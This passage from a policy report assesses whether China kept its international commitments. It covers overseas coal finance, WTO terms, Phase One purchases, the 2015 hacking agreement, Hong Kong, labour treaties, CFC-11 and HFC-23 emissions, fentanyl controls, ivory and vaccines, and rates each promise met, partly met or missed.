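Most of the plants now under construction were already being built a year earlier, and developers had started many of them before the speech. They include large grid plants in India, Bangladesh and Indonesia. A promise not to build "new" plants does not clearly forbid finishing ones already started, and a host country that has spent money on a half-built plant would object if it were abandoned. Nesan and colleagues found that projects rarely stop once construction begins.

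Captive plants are a harder problem for Beijing because many of them are new. Private Chinese companies build them to power their own smelters, especially nickel smelters in Indonesia. Inside Climate News' *China Helped Indonesia Build One of the World's Biggest, Youngest Coal Fleets* (2025) reports that in July 2025 Chinese entities were planning or building at least 17 units at nine Indonesian plants, largely for private industrial use. Another 27 planned or unfinished units had no known Chinese involvement, so Indonesia's demand for coal power does not depend only on China.

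A 330 MW unit at a nickel smelter in Indonesia was not on the 2024 list of announced projects but was running by July 2025. Three captive plants, one in Indonesia and two in Zimbabwe, first appeared as proposals that same year. They total 2.9 GW, and private Chinese firms were expected to fund all three. Captive plants that have started up since the pledge account for almost half of the expected lifetime emissions of all Chinese-backed plants now operating abroad.

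China's defenders can argue that Xi promised only to end official support, and that the state does not own these companies. That argument is reasonable if the promise covered only state finance, but it fits poorly with the words Xi used. *Rise in Chinese off-grid coal plants in Indonesia belies pledge* (Hutton, 2025) reports an allegation that Sinosure, China's state export-credit insurer, and Jiangsu Bank helped finance a captive plant in Indonesia. If that is true, and the deal came after September 2021, it would break the promise on either reading. But the allegation concerns one project, and does not show that state lending for coal has resumed more widely.

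No Chinese agency has the job of stopping such projects. The environment, commerce and foreign ministries and the NDRC have issued guidelines telling companies to use the best available technology and align their projects with the Paris Agreement, but these evidently did not stop the captive plants. In April 2025 the Chinese ambassador to Zimbabwe praised the planned 720 MW Titan coal plant as a key example of Chinese support for industry. No state bank has disclosed any funding for it. By September 2025 workers had done little more than clear the site and drill boreholes, and the police had detained the chairman of the main Chinese company involved.

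China largely kept its September promise, and did so quickly, if the promise was to end state finance for new coal plants abroad, but broke it if the promise was that Chinese companies would not build them. Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says China kept promise to stop funding overseas coal plants* (2026) uses the finance reading in its headline and reports that loopholes continue.

### Why the promise abroad held better

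China's promise on coal abroad was easier to keep partly because far fewer institutions had to comply. A handful of state banks and large state contractors had provided most of the money and engineering for overseas coal plants, so the central government could stop the lending by instructing them. At home, it had to restrain provincial governments, mining groups and power companies at once, during a shortage, while paying plants to stay open.

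Foreign demand for new coal plants was also falling. Outside China and India, 32 countries had new coal plants planned or under construction in 2025, down from 38 the year before, according to Lempriere. Solar power was becoming cheaper, and lenders worried about being left with plants that nobody needed. The Star's *China's overseas coal exit fuelled by the bottom line, not green leadership* (2023) reported that experts attributed China's withdrawal to commercial reasons, which would mean that Xi promised to leave a business that was already shrinking.

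Building fewer coal plants abroad also did little harm within China. Chinese equipment makers and builders lost orders, but fewer plants in countries such as Bangladesh and Kenya didn't put any Chinese province at risk of a blackout. The companies could sell solar panels, wind turbines and power lines to many of the same countries. Shandong Dingneng, a Chinese company that had studied two new coal units at Hwange in Zimbabwe, later announced wind and solar projects there instead, and the coal site remained untouched.

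Captive plants allow a rough test of these explanations. The companies that build them are private, so an instruction to the state banks does not reach them. They use the power themselves, so weak foreign demand for coal power matters less to them, and giving up coal would raise costs for Chinese-owned smelters. Captive plants have kept appearing since the promise, which suggests that the speech alone restrained very little. The test cannot distinguish between the three explanations, because all three would lead us to expect captive plants to continue.

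China's state banks may soon face a tougher test of the promise. Since the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, several Southeast Asian countries have burned more coal to replace lost oil and gas. Li Shuo of the Asia Society Policy Institute warns that their search for secure supplies could bring "another round of coal fever". If they ask Beijing for new coal plants, the commercial reasons for refusing will be weaker than in 2021, and the government will have to decide whether the promise still binds its banks.

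## Has China kept its trade, cyber and political commitments?

Beijing could end state finance for coal plants abroad by instructing a handful of banks. Its commitments on trade, hacking and political rights are harder to carry out, because they limit the state's control over its own economy, its spies or its opponents. Most are also formal agreements rather than lines in a speech. One, the terms on which China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), allowed other governments to take China before a tribunal and raise tariffs on its goods if it lost and did nothing.

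### The WTO terms of 2001

China joined the WTO on 11 December 2001. Some of its promises had numerical targets and deadlines, and it met the main one on schedule, cutting its average tariff from 15.3 percent in 2001 to 9.8 percent by 2010, according to official figures. Other promises were broader and applied from the start. China promised that state-owned companies would buy and sell "based solely on commercial considerations", that markets would set prices in every sector apart from listed exceptions, and that officials would not require foreign firms to hand over technology to get permission to invest.

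People who argue about whether China "cheats" at the WTO are often answering different questions. *Does China Comply with Its WTO Obligations?* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2019) distinguishes whether China obeys rulings against it from whether it follows the rules when no one has brought a case.

China has a good record of complying with World Trade Organization (WTO) rulings. Zhou, a law professor, counts 34 matters in which other members had sued China by October 2021 in *The Impact of the WTO Dispute Settlement System on China*. Of the 27 that were complete, China had settled 15 and implemented rulings in 12. It removed illegal subsidies for wind turbines, export duties on rare earths (metals used in magnets and electronics) and discriminatory charges on car parts. Zhou finds only one major failure, over the right to import films, where China instead agreed with the United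 States to let in more American films. Leaving aside disputes over anti-dumping and similar duties, he rates China's record above those of the other main players.

China was slow, though, and delay benefits a losing government because WTO tribunals tell it to stop the violation but do not make it pay for past harm. The car-parts case took about three and a half years, and by the end China's car industry was the second largest in the world. In disputes over anti-dumping duties, which governments put on imports they consider unfairly cheap, China usually complied by reopening its own investigation while the duty stayed in force. Duties on American electrical steel lasted from April 2010 to April 2015, and duties on American chicken from 2010 to 2018.

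China has also repeated conduct after losing a case over it. In 2016, a year after China dropped the rare-earth duties, the United States and the European Union (EU) sued over similar restrictions on other raw materials, which China also removed quickly. Zhou points out that the United States and the EU use the same loopholes and face more compliance proceedings and retaliation requests than China.

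Webster (2014), in *Paper Compliance*, is more doubtful. He agrees that China has a strong record and has changed its laws to fit WTO rules, but argues that this does not guarantee a change in practice. Bank cards are an example. The United States maintained that China had promised to open its card-payment market by December 2006, and it won a WTO case in 2012. China then revised its regulations, which Zhou's table records as implementation. Yet in the 2020 trade deal with Washington, China still promised only to review applications from Visa, Mastercard and American Express. American Express began clearing payments in China that year, and Mastercard in 2024, both through joint ventures.

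The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) reports to Congress each year on China's compliance with WTO rules. The latest edition, USTR's *2025 Report to Congress on China's WTO Compliance* (2026), still lists industrial plans, state-owned enterprises, subsidies, technology transfer and export restraints among its concerns. The previous edition called China's record "poor" and its state-led approach "predatory", according to Finn's *USTR Report Criticizes WTO Compliance by China* (2025). Katherine Tai, then the trade representative, said when that edition was released that China's approach "runs counter to the norms and principles" of the WTO (USTR, 2025).

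USTR has acknowledged that norms and principles are not quite the same as rules. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *China, Not U.S., Is Pursuing Trade Decoupling, USTR Says* quotes a USTR report that attributes the "vast majority of the harm" to China's state-led model, not to its "periodic non-compliance" with existing rules. The scholars and the trade office therefore disagree less than they seem to. China mostly obeys specific rulings, but it has not become the market economy that many members expected.

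The main dispute is whether China promised to become a market economy when it joined the WTO. Zhou thinks that the clauses on commercial purchasing and market prices come close to such a promise but do not oblige China to change its economic model. No government has sued under these clauses, so no tribunal has ruled on the question. Some conduct would be hard to sue over anyway. In 2020, for example, Chinese officials reportedly told state importers to stop buying Australian coal, and issued no written measure that Australia could challenge.

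China's government says it "strictly complies" with WTO rules. Since 2023 its commerce ministry (MOFCOM) has published a yearly report on American compliance, and in October 2025 it accused the United States of trade bullying and double standards.

Outside pressure to comply has since weakened. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of its judges. A government that loses a case can now keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing it. Zhou notes that China has done this once. Almost all of China's good record of complying with rulings dates from the years when the system worked. In 2025 China again restricted rare-earth exports, this time by requiring licences on security grounds, and nobody has obtained a binding ruling on these restrictions.

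China's compliance with WTO rulings is rated "met", though with delays. Its compliance with the wider terms of its WTO entry is rated "met in part or on a narrow reading".

China has still not fulfilled one promise from 2001, to join the Government Procurement Agreement "as soon as possible". Members of the agreement let each other's companies bid for government contracts. China applied in December 2007 and had made seven offers by October 2019, but the members did not accept them. The trade-law blog Djaghe noted, in a comment on one of the Chinese reports, that the United States still had no procurement obligations to China. The phrase "as soon as possible" sets no date, but nobody in 2001 would have taken it to mean 25 years, so this promise is rated "missed".

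### The Phase One purchases

In January 2020 China and the United States signed the Phase One trade deal, which paused the tariff war that had begun in 2018. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026), China agreed to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have bought at the 2017 rate. The increase was to consist of $77.7 billion of manufactured goods, $52.4 billion of energy, $37.9 billion of services and $32 billion of farm products.

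Few Chinese pledges are as easy to check as the phase one promise to buy an extra 200 billion dollars of US exports. *US-China phase one tracker* (2021), by the economist Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, compared monthly customs data from both countries with the commitments. His final count, reported in The Jakarta Post's *China didn't buy any of $200 billion US exports pledged in deal* (2022), was that China bought 288.8 billion dollars of exports, or 57 percent of the 502.4 billion it had committed to. Without the extra 200 billion, the commitment would have been 302.4 billion, so China bought less than if it had kept buying at the 2017 rate.

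The pandemic explains part of the shortfall, because Chinese tourists and students stayed at home. American travel exports to China, which include education, fell from 30.7 billion dollars in 2017 to 15.7 billion in 2020 and 11.2 billion in 2021, according to figures that the Chinese government reproduces. Over 2020 and 2021, these exports were about 35 billion dollars below the 2017 rate, roughly a sixth of the total shortfall. The pandemic is a much weaker excuse for the shortfall in goods, because China's imports from the whole world were about 30 percent higher in 2021 than in 2020, in dollar terms.

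Other causes had little to do with the virus. Swine fever had killed many of China's pigs, which reduced demand for soybean feed, and China kept its retaliatory tariffs on American goods, as the Los Angeles Times article *How China took Trump to the cleaners in their big trade deal* (2020) pointed out. Regulators had grounded Boeing's 737 MAX. The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, adds that China was deliberately buying food and energy from other suppliers.

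The targets were also too high. China would have had to buy about 80 percent more in 2021 than in 2017. In Semafor's *Failed 2019 US-Beijing trade deal holds lessons for summit*, Bown calls the commitments "completely unrealistic". He had concluded in 2022 that governments should not make deals that fail as soon as something unforeseen happens (Bown, *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports*).

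Beijing could still have ordered more than it did, though at a cost to its own buyers. The Chinese government controls or influences purchases of the main American exports, including aircraft, farm goods and energy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Trade Relations* (2026). The verdict is "missed", but nobody could realistically have reached the target, so the 57 percent figure is weaker evidence of bad faith than it appears.

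By contrast, *China's Position on Some Issues Concerning China-US Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), from China's State Council Information Office, states that China "scrupulously" fulfilled its obligations despite the pandemic and disrupted supply chains, and that Washington broke the deal by tightening export controls and sanctions. Most of its evidence concerns the parts of the deal that set rules. After the signing, China revised its criminal and patent laws and its courts' guidance on trade secrets, let more than 600 American firms export beef to China, and allowed American banks to fully own their Chinese securities companies.

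Those changes are real, but the deal did not cause all of them. According to the white paper, China removed its ownership caps on banks in 2018 and banned forced technology transfer in March 2019, ten months before the signing. China had already promised in 2001 not to force technology transfer, and had always denied doing so.

The US government has not accepted China's account. In January 2025 USTR announced a review of China's compliance, and that October it opened a formal investigation. *USTR Releases the President's 2026 Trade Policy Agenda* reports that the investigation was still part of American plans for 2026. USTR's 2026 annual report on intellectual property calls the pace of Chinese reform slow, according to the National Law Review. The rules part of Phase One is best rated "met in part or on a narrow reading", because outsiders can read the new laws but see little of how officials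 apply them.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a new truce in October 2025, which also covered drug control. The White House said China would buy at least 12 million tonnes of soybeans by the end of 2025 and 25 million tonnes in each of the next three years. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in January 2026 that China had completed the first 12 million tonnes of purchases. These targets look much easier to meet, because China was buying roughly 25 million tonnes a year before the tariff fight of 2025. Before the two leaders met again in May 2026, Bown suggested that a joint Board of Trade could help ensure that promised purchases happen.

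### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

Phase One lists "electronic intrusions" among the ways of stealing a trade secret, so China in effect promised again not to hack companies. On 25 September 2015, Xi and President Obama had announced in Washington that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by computer to give companies a competitive advantage. The 2015 promise took effect at once and had no end date.

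The promise did not cover most spying. A government could still hack another's ministries, or a defence contractor, for military purposes. The agreement would not have forbidden the theft of more than 21 million people's personnel records from the US federal government, which American officials had discovered that year and believed to be the work of Chinese intruders.

For a while the hacking fell sharply. FireEye, an American security company, reported in June 2016 on 262 intrusions by 72 groups it linked to China. These fell from more than 60 a month in 2013 to fewer than ten a month by the spring of 2016. But CrowdStrike, a rival firm, saw attempted intrusions at seven American technology and drug companies within about three weeks of the announcement.

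FireEye's series also weakens the case for crediting the agreement, because the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before it. Other events around that time may have contributed. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking steel, solar and nuclear companies. Xi was also cracking down on corruption in the army, where some hackers were probably selling their services on the side. In August 2015 the American press reported that Washington was preparing sanctions, which may have persuaded Xi to make the promise. At the end of that year he reorganised the armed forces and put military hacking under a new command.

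The hackers may also have become harder to detect. FireEye could count only the intrusions it found, and after 2015 much of the hacking seems to have passed from the army to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and its contractors. Both were more careful. One group broke into companies that run other companies' computer systems, and reached the clients from there. If easily detected attacks fell while stealthier ones rose, FireEye's count would have dropped just as if China had hacked less, at least for a year or two.

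Later evidence suggests that any restraint was short-lived. In November 2017 American prosecutors charged three employees of a security firm in Guangzhou with hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and the navigation company Trimble. The prosecutors said the campaign had lasted until May 2017. USTR concluded in 2018 that China engaged in computer-enabled theft of trade secrets. In November that year Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement, although he accepted that the number of attacks had fallen dramatically after 2015. A month later the United States charged two men who it said had worked with the Ministry of State Security to steal from dozens of companies, and Britain and other allies accused China of breaking its commitment.

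The United States has continued to bring charges over Chinese hacking. In July 2025 Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, a Chinese man whom American prosecutors accuse of stealing Covid-19 research from universities in 2020 on the orders of Shanghai's state security bureau. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged 12 other people and described a market in which private hackers sold stolen data to Chinese security agencies. Such a market would let Beijing say that it neither conducted nor knowingly supported a given theft.

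China denies all of this. Its foreign ministry called the December 2018 charges fabricated, and officials regularly describe China as a major victim of hacking, particularly by the United States. Courts have rarely tested the evidence, because most of the accused are in China. But the accusations come from several governments and private firms, and they describe the hacking of civilian companies with no obvious military value. The promise is rated "met in part or on a narrow reading" for roughly its first year and "missed" after that. It is unknown how much of the early decline in hacking was real restraint.

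### Hong Kong and the Joint Declaration

China's promise on Hong Kong is a treaty, unlike its hacking promise, which was a political understanding. Britain and China signed the Joint Declaration in December 1984 and registered it with the United Nations. In it, China stated that after it took back the British colony on 1 July 1997, Hong Kong would have a "high degree of autonomy" except in foreign affairs and defence. Hong Kong would keep its own courts with the power of final judgment, its capitalist economy, and freedoms including speech, the press and assembly. These policies were to stay unchanged for 50 years, until 2047.

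For two decades China kept most of this, despite disputes over elections and over Beijing's interpretations of Hong Kong's constitution. Very large protests broke out in the city in 2019. On 30 June 2020 the standing committee of China's legislature imposed a national security law on Hong Kong without a vote in the city's legislature. The law punishes secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces with up to life in prison. Hong Kong's chief executive chooses which judges may hear the cases, the standing committee has the final say on interpreting the law, and mainland courts can take over some prosecutions. Beijing also set up a security office in the city that is outside Hong Kong's jurisdiction.

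In March 2021 Beijing rewrote Hong Kong's election rules. Voters now directly elect 20 of the legislature's 90 members, down from 35 of 70, and a committee screens every candidate for patriotism. In November 2024 courts sentenced 45 opposition figures to between four and ten years in prison for organising an unofficial primary election. In December 2025 the Democratic Party, once the largest opposition party, voted to dissolve itself, and a court convicted the newspaper publisher Jimmy Lai of conspiring to collude with foreign forces. Britain has said since March 2021 that China is in continuing breach of the Sino-British Joint Declaration.

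Beijing says it has kept its promises on Hong Kong. It says the security law restored order after the riots and affects only a small number of people, and that the city keeps its own currency, customs, low taxes and common-law courts. Beijing also argues that the promises do not bind it. In June 2017 Lu Kang, a foreign ministry spokesman, called the Sino-British Joint Declaration a historical document that no longer had any practical significance. Chinese officials add that the policies in it were China's own statements, and that Britain has had no right to supervise the city since 1997.

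The second defence has a basis in the drafting, since the paragraph on Hong Kong's future begins with China declaring its own policies. But the two governments then agreed to implement those declarations, and under the text the declaration and its annexes are equally binding. The promise also covers the 50 years after 1997, so it would be odd if it stopped binding China when that period began. Britain cannot easily take the dispute to court, because the treaty has no procedure for disputes and China does not accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

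China's 50-year promise on Hong Kong runs until 2047, so its economic half is rated "not yet testable", though the record so far is fairly good. The political half is rated "missed" because China promised to leave political freedoms unchanged and has already changed them.

### Human rights and labour treaties

The Joint Declaration also kept the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in force in Hong Kong, where Britain had applied it in 1976. China signed this treaty for itself on 5 October 1998. It covers fair trials, free speech, freedom of association and genuine elections. Signing obliges a government not to defeat a treaty's purpose, but only ratification binds it to the contents, and 28 years later China has not ratified. (It ratified the companion treaty on economic and social rights in 2001, with a reservation on the right to form trade unions.)

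China never set a date for ratifying the covenant. President Hu Jintao said in 2004 that the government would submit it to the legislature once conditions were ripe, and later human rights plans repeated that the government was preparing for ratification. Some of this preparation was real. In 2013 China abolished "re-education through labour", under which police could detain people for years without trial, and between 2011 and 2015 it cut the number of capital crimes from 68 to 46. But it could hardly ratify the articles on elections and association without changing its political system or attaching large reservations.

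The United States signed the economic and social covenant in 1977 and still has not ratified it, so China is not the only country to delay this long. China's promise to ratify has no deadline, so it is "not yet testable", although China has given no sign of moving closer to ratification.

China acted faster on forced labour. In an investment agreement concluded in principle with the European Union in December 2020, it promised to make "continued and sustained efforts" to ratify two forced-labour conventions of the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work. The European Parliament froze the agreement in May 2021 after China sanctioned some of its members. China's legislature approved both conventions in April 2022, although the agreement was still frozen, and they took effect for China in August 2023. The promise was to pursue ratification, so it is rated "met".

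China's compliance with the conventions is disputed. One of them forbids forced labour as a means of political education, economic development, or ethnic and religious discrimination. China is accused of similar practices in Xinjiang, the north-western region where it detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims from 2017. In August 2022 the UN human rights office found that labour schemes there appeared to be discriminatory and to involve elements of coercion. China says that the schemes are voluntary and reduce poverty, and that everyone in its "vocational training" centres had graduated by the end of 2019.

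Independent inspectors cannot work freely in Xinjiang, so outsiders rely on satellite images, leaked police files, official documents and the testimony of people who have left. The available evidence indicates that China has breached the forced labour conventions, but without free access nobody can say how many workers the labour schemes still coerce. Since June 2022 the United States has presumed that any goods from Xinjiang involve forced labour and has barred them unless the importer proves otherwise. The EU will ban products of forced labour from its market from December 2027.

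## Has China kept its promises on ozone-destroying gases, drugs, wildlife, vaccines and aid?

Outsiders can check China's industrial gas emissions more easily than its labour schemes in Xinjiang, because wind carries the gases past instruments in neighbouring countries. China's promises under the ozone treaty are therefore among the few whose results foreigners can measure without Chinese data.

### CFC-11

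The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires its members to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. China joined in 1991 and, as a developing country, had until 2010 to stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and insulating foam. It received more money than any other country from the treaty's fund for helping poorer members switch to substitutes, and it reported that it had met the deadline. Yang (2024), in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, calls China's record up to then strong.

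In May 2018 a team led by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as it had before 2012, although countries said they were making almost none. Someone seemed to be emitting about 13,000 extra tonnes a year, probably in East Asia.

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, narrowed down the source using stations at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. The instruments there record a steady background level when clean ocean air arrives and a spike when the wind has crossed a polluting region. The team used weather models to trace the path of the air in each spike, then calculated which emissions on the ground would best reproduce the measurements.

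"Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations" found that eastern China emitted 7,000 tonnes a year more CFC-11 in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This was at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. The paper found no significant increase in the other countries whose emissions the monitoring stations could measure, but many parts of the world have no suitable station, so nobody knows where the rest came from.

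Meanwhile the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, had bought and tested chemicals from Chinese suppliers. It found that makers of polyurethane foam were using CFC-11 to make the foam expand. Using the banned chemical had become more profitable because China had begun phasing out the usual substitute in 2013, to keep another of its promises under the Montreal Protocol, and substitutes had become more expensive.

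At a treaty meeting in July 2018, China's delegation at first dismissed the EIA's claims as "baseless accusations". Inspectors then checked 1,172 companies between August and October, and in November the delegation admitted that China's monitoring system was "extremely weak", according to Yang. The government's account, circulated as UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), describes three hidden CFC-11 plants, one of them behind a seafood workshop. Officials also posted inspectors at all 16 companies that produce carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11, and ordered them to install meters. The first penalties were small. Six companies that had used CFC-11 paid a total of 1.4 million yuan (about 200,000 dollars). In 2024 the government raised the penalties substantially.

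Emissions soon fell, as these figures from NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) show.

| CFC-11 emissions (thousand tonnes a year) | Eastern China | World |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2008–2012 | 7.2 ± 1.5 | 56 ± 10 |
| 2014–2017 (world: 2014–2018) | 15 ± 4 | 70 ± 10 |
| 2019 | 5 ± 1 | 52 ± 10 |

It is less clear how much of the fall the crackdown caused. The treaty's technical experts estimated illegal production at 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year, and the EIA told Cooling Post that three small plants could not account for that. Chinese authorities seized and destroyed only 84 tonnes between 2010 and mid-2018, according to China Daily. Most producers therefore seem to have stopped without being caught.

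Some CFC-11 production may have stopped before the scandal broke. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, found that emissions of two chemicals associated with making CFC-11 fell one to two years before emissions of CFC-11 itself, which suggests production was already declining in 2017–2018. They still think timely reporting and the response of Chinese industry and government may have helped avoid a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery. But up to 112,000 extra tonnes of the gas remain in products such as foam and will leak out for years.

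China's promise to end CFC production by 2010 is "met in part or on a narrow reading". The state did not organise the breach, and it acted within months after foreigners published evidence. But the treaty requires governments to control their companies, and China failed to do so for about five years.

### HFC-23

The same station at Gosan has since recorded a second discrepancy, which Beijing has not resolved. HFC-23 is an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant and raw material for non-stick plastics. HFC-23 barely harms the ozone layer, but over a century a tonne of it warms the climate as much as 14,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which China joined in 2021, requires countries to destroy HFC-23 "to the extent practicable".

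China had reported near-complete destruction of HFC-23 even earlier. Its plants said they had dealt with 45 percent of the gas in 2015 and 99.8 percent in 2018. If so, emissions should have almost vanished. But *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (Adam, Western and colleagues, 2024) found that eastern China emitted about 5,100 tonnes a year in 2021–2023, only slightly less than the 5,800 tonnes it emitted in 2015.

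*Response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025), by the treaty's scientific advisers, estimates that eastern China emitted 5,600 tonnes of the gas in 2023, while China reported 900 tonnes for the whole country. China's factories generated 19,200 tonnes that year. If all the measured emissions came from these factories, they released at least 29 percent of what they generated, compared with about 5 percent according to the reported figures. The excess warms the climate about as much as 70 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or roughly half a percent of China's greenhouse gas emissions.

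Eastern China explains only about 40 percent of the worldwide gap between reported and measured emissions. India reported no emissions in 2021 and 2022, and Russia reported about as much as China in 2020 and 2021, but no station is well placed to check either country. China gets more scrutiny partly because it lies upwind of a station in Korea. Other industrial sources could also account for some of the gas, though Adam and colleagues think they explain little. In September 2026 the treaty's technical panel, TEAP, compared the global totals for 2024 in its *Response to Decision XXXVII/2*. Factories reported 1,003 tonnes, and other known sources raised the total to no more than about 3,500 tonnes, compared with 14,000 tonnes measured in the air.

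Measurement from abroad worked better against CFC-11 than against HFC-23. Almost any new CFC-11 production was illegal, so a spike was strong evidence of a breach, and the producers were small clandestine firms that no ministry had a reason to protect. Factories may legally generate HFC-23, and the dispute is about how much of it they destroy. Megumi Seki, who heads the treaty's secretariat, said that reported destruction is "taken at the face value" and that no non-compliance case was under investigation, according to Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels*. China planned to start monitoring ozone-depleting gases with its own stations in 2022. If its HFC-23 figures are right, it could easily defend them by publishing such measurements for that gas too.

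The HFC-23 promise is "met in part or on a narrow reading", because Chinese plants probably destroy most of the gas but far less than they report. Still, eastern China's HFC-23 emissions have fallen about 30 percent from their 2018–2019 peak.

### Fentanyl

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that hospitals use as a painkiller and that has killed hundreds of thousands of Americans. In the mid-2010s, Chinese sellers mailed much of it directly to the United States. When the Chinese government banned one version, chemists altered the molecule slightly and sold the new one legally. Xi promised to control all fentanyl-type substances as a class in December 2018, at the dinner in Buenos Aires where he and Trump agreed to a truce in their tariff war.

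The rule took effect on 1 May 2019. Fulcrum's *Sino-US action against drugs keeps functional cooperation high* concludes that the rule ended direct flows to the United States. This promise is "met" and is one of the clearest cases where a Chinese pledge of restraint worked.

It did not end the trade. Chinese companies began selling precursors, the chemicals used to make fentanyl, and Mexican gangs turned them into the drug. Precursors are harder to control because many have legal uses and a chemist can often replace one with another.

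China's cooperation on precursors has depended on its relations with Washington. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. China retaliated by suspending several sets of talks, including those on drugs. It resumed them only after Xi met President Biden in California in November 2023, when Washington lifted trade restrictions on a Chinese police forensic institute, as Beijing had long demanded. The 2019 ban stayed in force throughout, but Beijing withheld the talks and its help with investigations, which it could stop and restart without harming itself.

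After the talks resumed, China promised tighter controls on three fentanyl precursors, and these took effect in September 2024. Michigan Public's *Critics wary as China promises tighter fentanyl controls* (2024) reported that White House officials saw better cooperation but some experts were sceptical. The Lowy Institute's *US-China fentanyl deal will not stop America's opioid crisis* reported that online sellers switched to other chemicals after a short adjustment.

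In early 2025 Trump pressed for more by putting a 10 percent tariff on all Chinese goods over fentanyl, then raising it to 20 percent. Beijing accused him of "blackmail", but in a single week in June it took several steps that Washington wanted, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China takes action on key US fentanyl demands* (2025). In the October truce, the United States halved the tariff. In return, China agreed to stop shipping certain chemicals to North America and strictly control exports of others, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S. to Ease Tariffs, Ship Fees, Export Restrictions on China*. On 10 November Beijing restricted exports of 13 chemicals to the United States, Canada and Mexico, according to AP's *China announces restrictions on chemicals after deal with Trump on fentanyl tariffs*.

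Both governments were bargaining. Washington had imposed the fentanyl tariff first, and it suspended several other trade measures for only a year, until 10 November 2026, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind the fentanyl tariff did not authorise tariffs. Beijing has therefore lost part of what it received in exchange for the controls, and enforcing them anyway would be better evidence of commitment than issuing them was.

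American deaths involving synthetic opioids such as fentanyl fell from 72,776 in 2023 to 47,735 in 2024. In testimony to the House of Representatives, Liu (2026) cites research arguing that the fall fits a shortage of fentanyl, possibly linked to Chinese action on precursors, but warns that this is not settled. Another possible explanation is the wider availability of drugs that reverse overdoses. Deaths were also already falling when the 2024 controls took effect, which is a reason not to give them much of the credit.

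China's 2024 and 2025 promises on drug precursors are "met in part or on a narrow reading". China issued the rules it promised, but sellers evaded the earlier rules, and outsiders cannot see how strictly officials apply the newer ones.

### Ivory

China's promise to end its ivory trade had a firm deadline and did not depend on any later agreement. In September 2015 Xi and Obama announced that both countries would take steps to halt their domestic ivory trade. At the end of 2016 the State Council ordered licensed carvers and shops to close within a year, and since 31 December 2017 it has been illegal to buy or sell elephant ivory in China, except for some antiques.

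Ivory prices fell before the ban took effect. The wholesale price of raw legal ivory dropped by almost two-thirds after China announced its plans (Cruise, *China's legal ivory trade is 'dying' as prices fall*). On Beijing's black market, the price of raw ivory fell 20 to 25 percent between 2015 and 2016 and another 50 percent in 2017 (TRAFFIC, *New study finds China's ivory market shrinking*). If the closure had only cut supply, prices should have risen, so demand must have weakened. But the ban was not the only cause, since traders may have been selling off stock before the deadline, and Xi's anti-corruption campaign had made expensive gifts to officials risky.

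Surveys also suggest that ivory buying fell. In 2017, 31 percent of respondents said they had recently bought ivory, and in 2018, 14 percent said they had done so in the past year, according to Mongabay's *New research measures impacts of China's elephant ivory trade ban* (2018). WWF's *Demand for elephant ivory in China drops to lowest level* reports that the share who intended to buy ivory had fallen from 43 to 19 percent by 2020. People may be reluctant to admit to a purchase that has become a crime, so the true fall is probably smaller. But TRAFFIC, which monitors the wildlife trade, also counted 61 percent fewer new online ivory advertisements per month in 2017 than in 2016, and that count does not depend on what buyers admit.

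Some of the ivory trade moved to neighbouring countries, as conservationists had feared. WWF's *Two years after China bans elephant ivory trade, demand drops* found that one group, people who often travel abroad, had bought more ivory since the ban. Seizures are harder to interpret, because they rise both when smuggling grows and when customs officers work harder. In March 2019 Chinese customs seized 7.5 tonnes of tusks in one operation, which shows that smugglers still expected to find buyers and that officers were looking for smugglers.

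The promise to end the domestic trade is "met", on time. It was also cheap to keep, since the legal industry was tiny.

### Vaccines

In August 2021, when most poor countries had few Covid vaccines, Xi said that China would strive to provide two billion doses to the world that year. He also offered $100 million to COVAX, the international scheme that bought vaccines for poorer countries. In September he promised to donate another 100 million doses by the end of the year.

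China's promise to "provide" vaccine covered sales as well as gifts, and most doses were sold. Outside trackers counted more than 1.8 billion doses sold and about 330 million donated over the whole pandemic, so roughly 15 percent were gifts. Chinese officials said at the end of 2021 that China had provided more than two billion doses. Their total included vaccine shipped in bulk for other countries to bottle, and independent counts of finished deliveries were lower. The promise is therefore "met in part or on a narrow reading". Its practical value was greater than the share of gifts suggests, because in early 2021 many governments could not buy enough vaccine elsewhere at any price.

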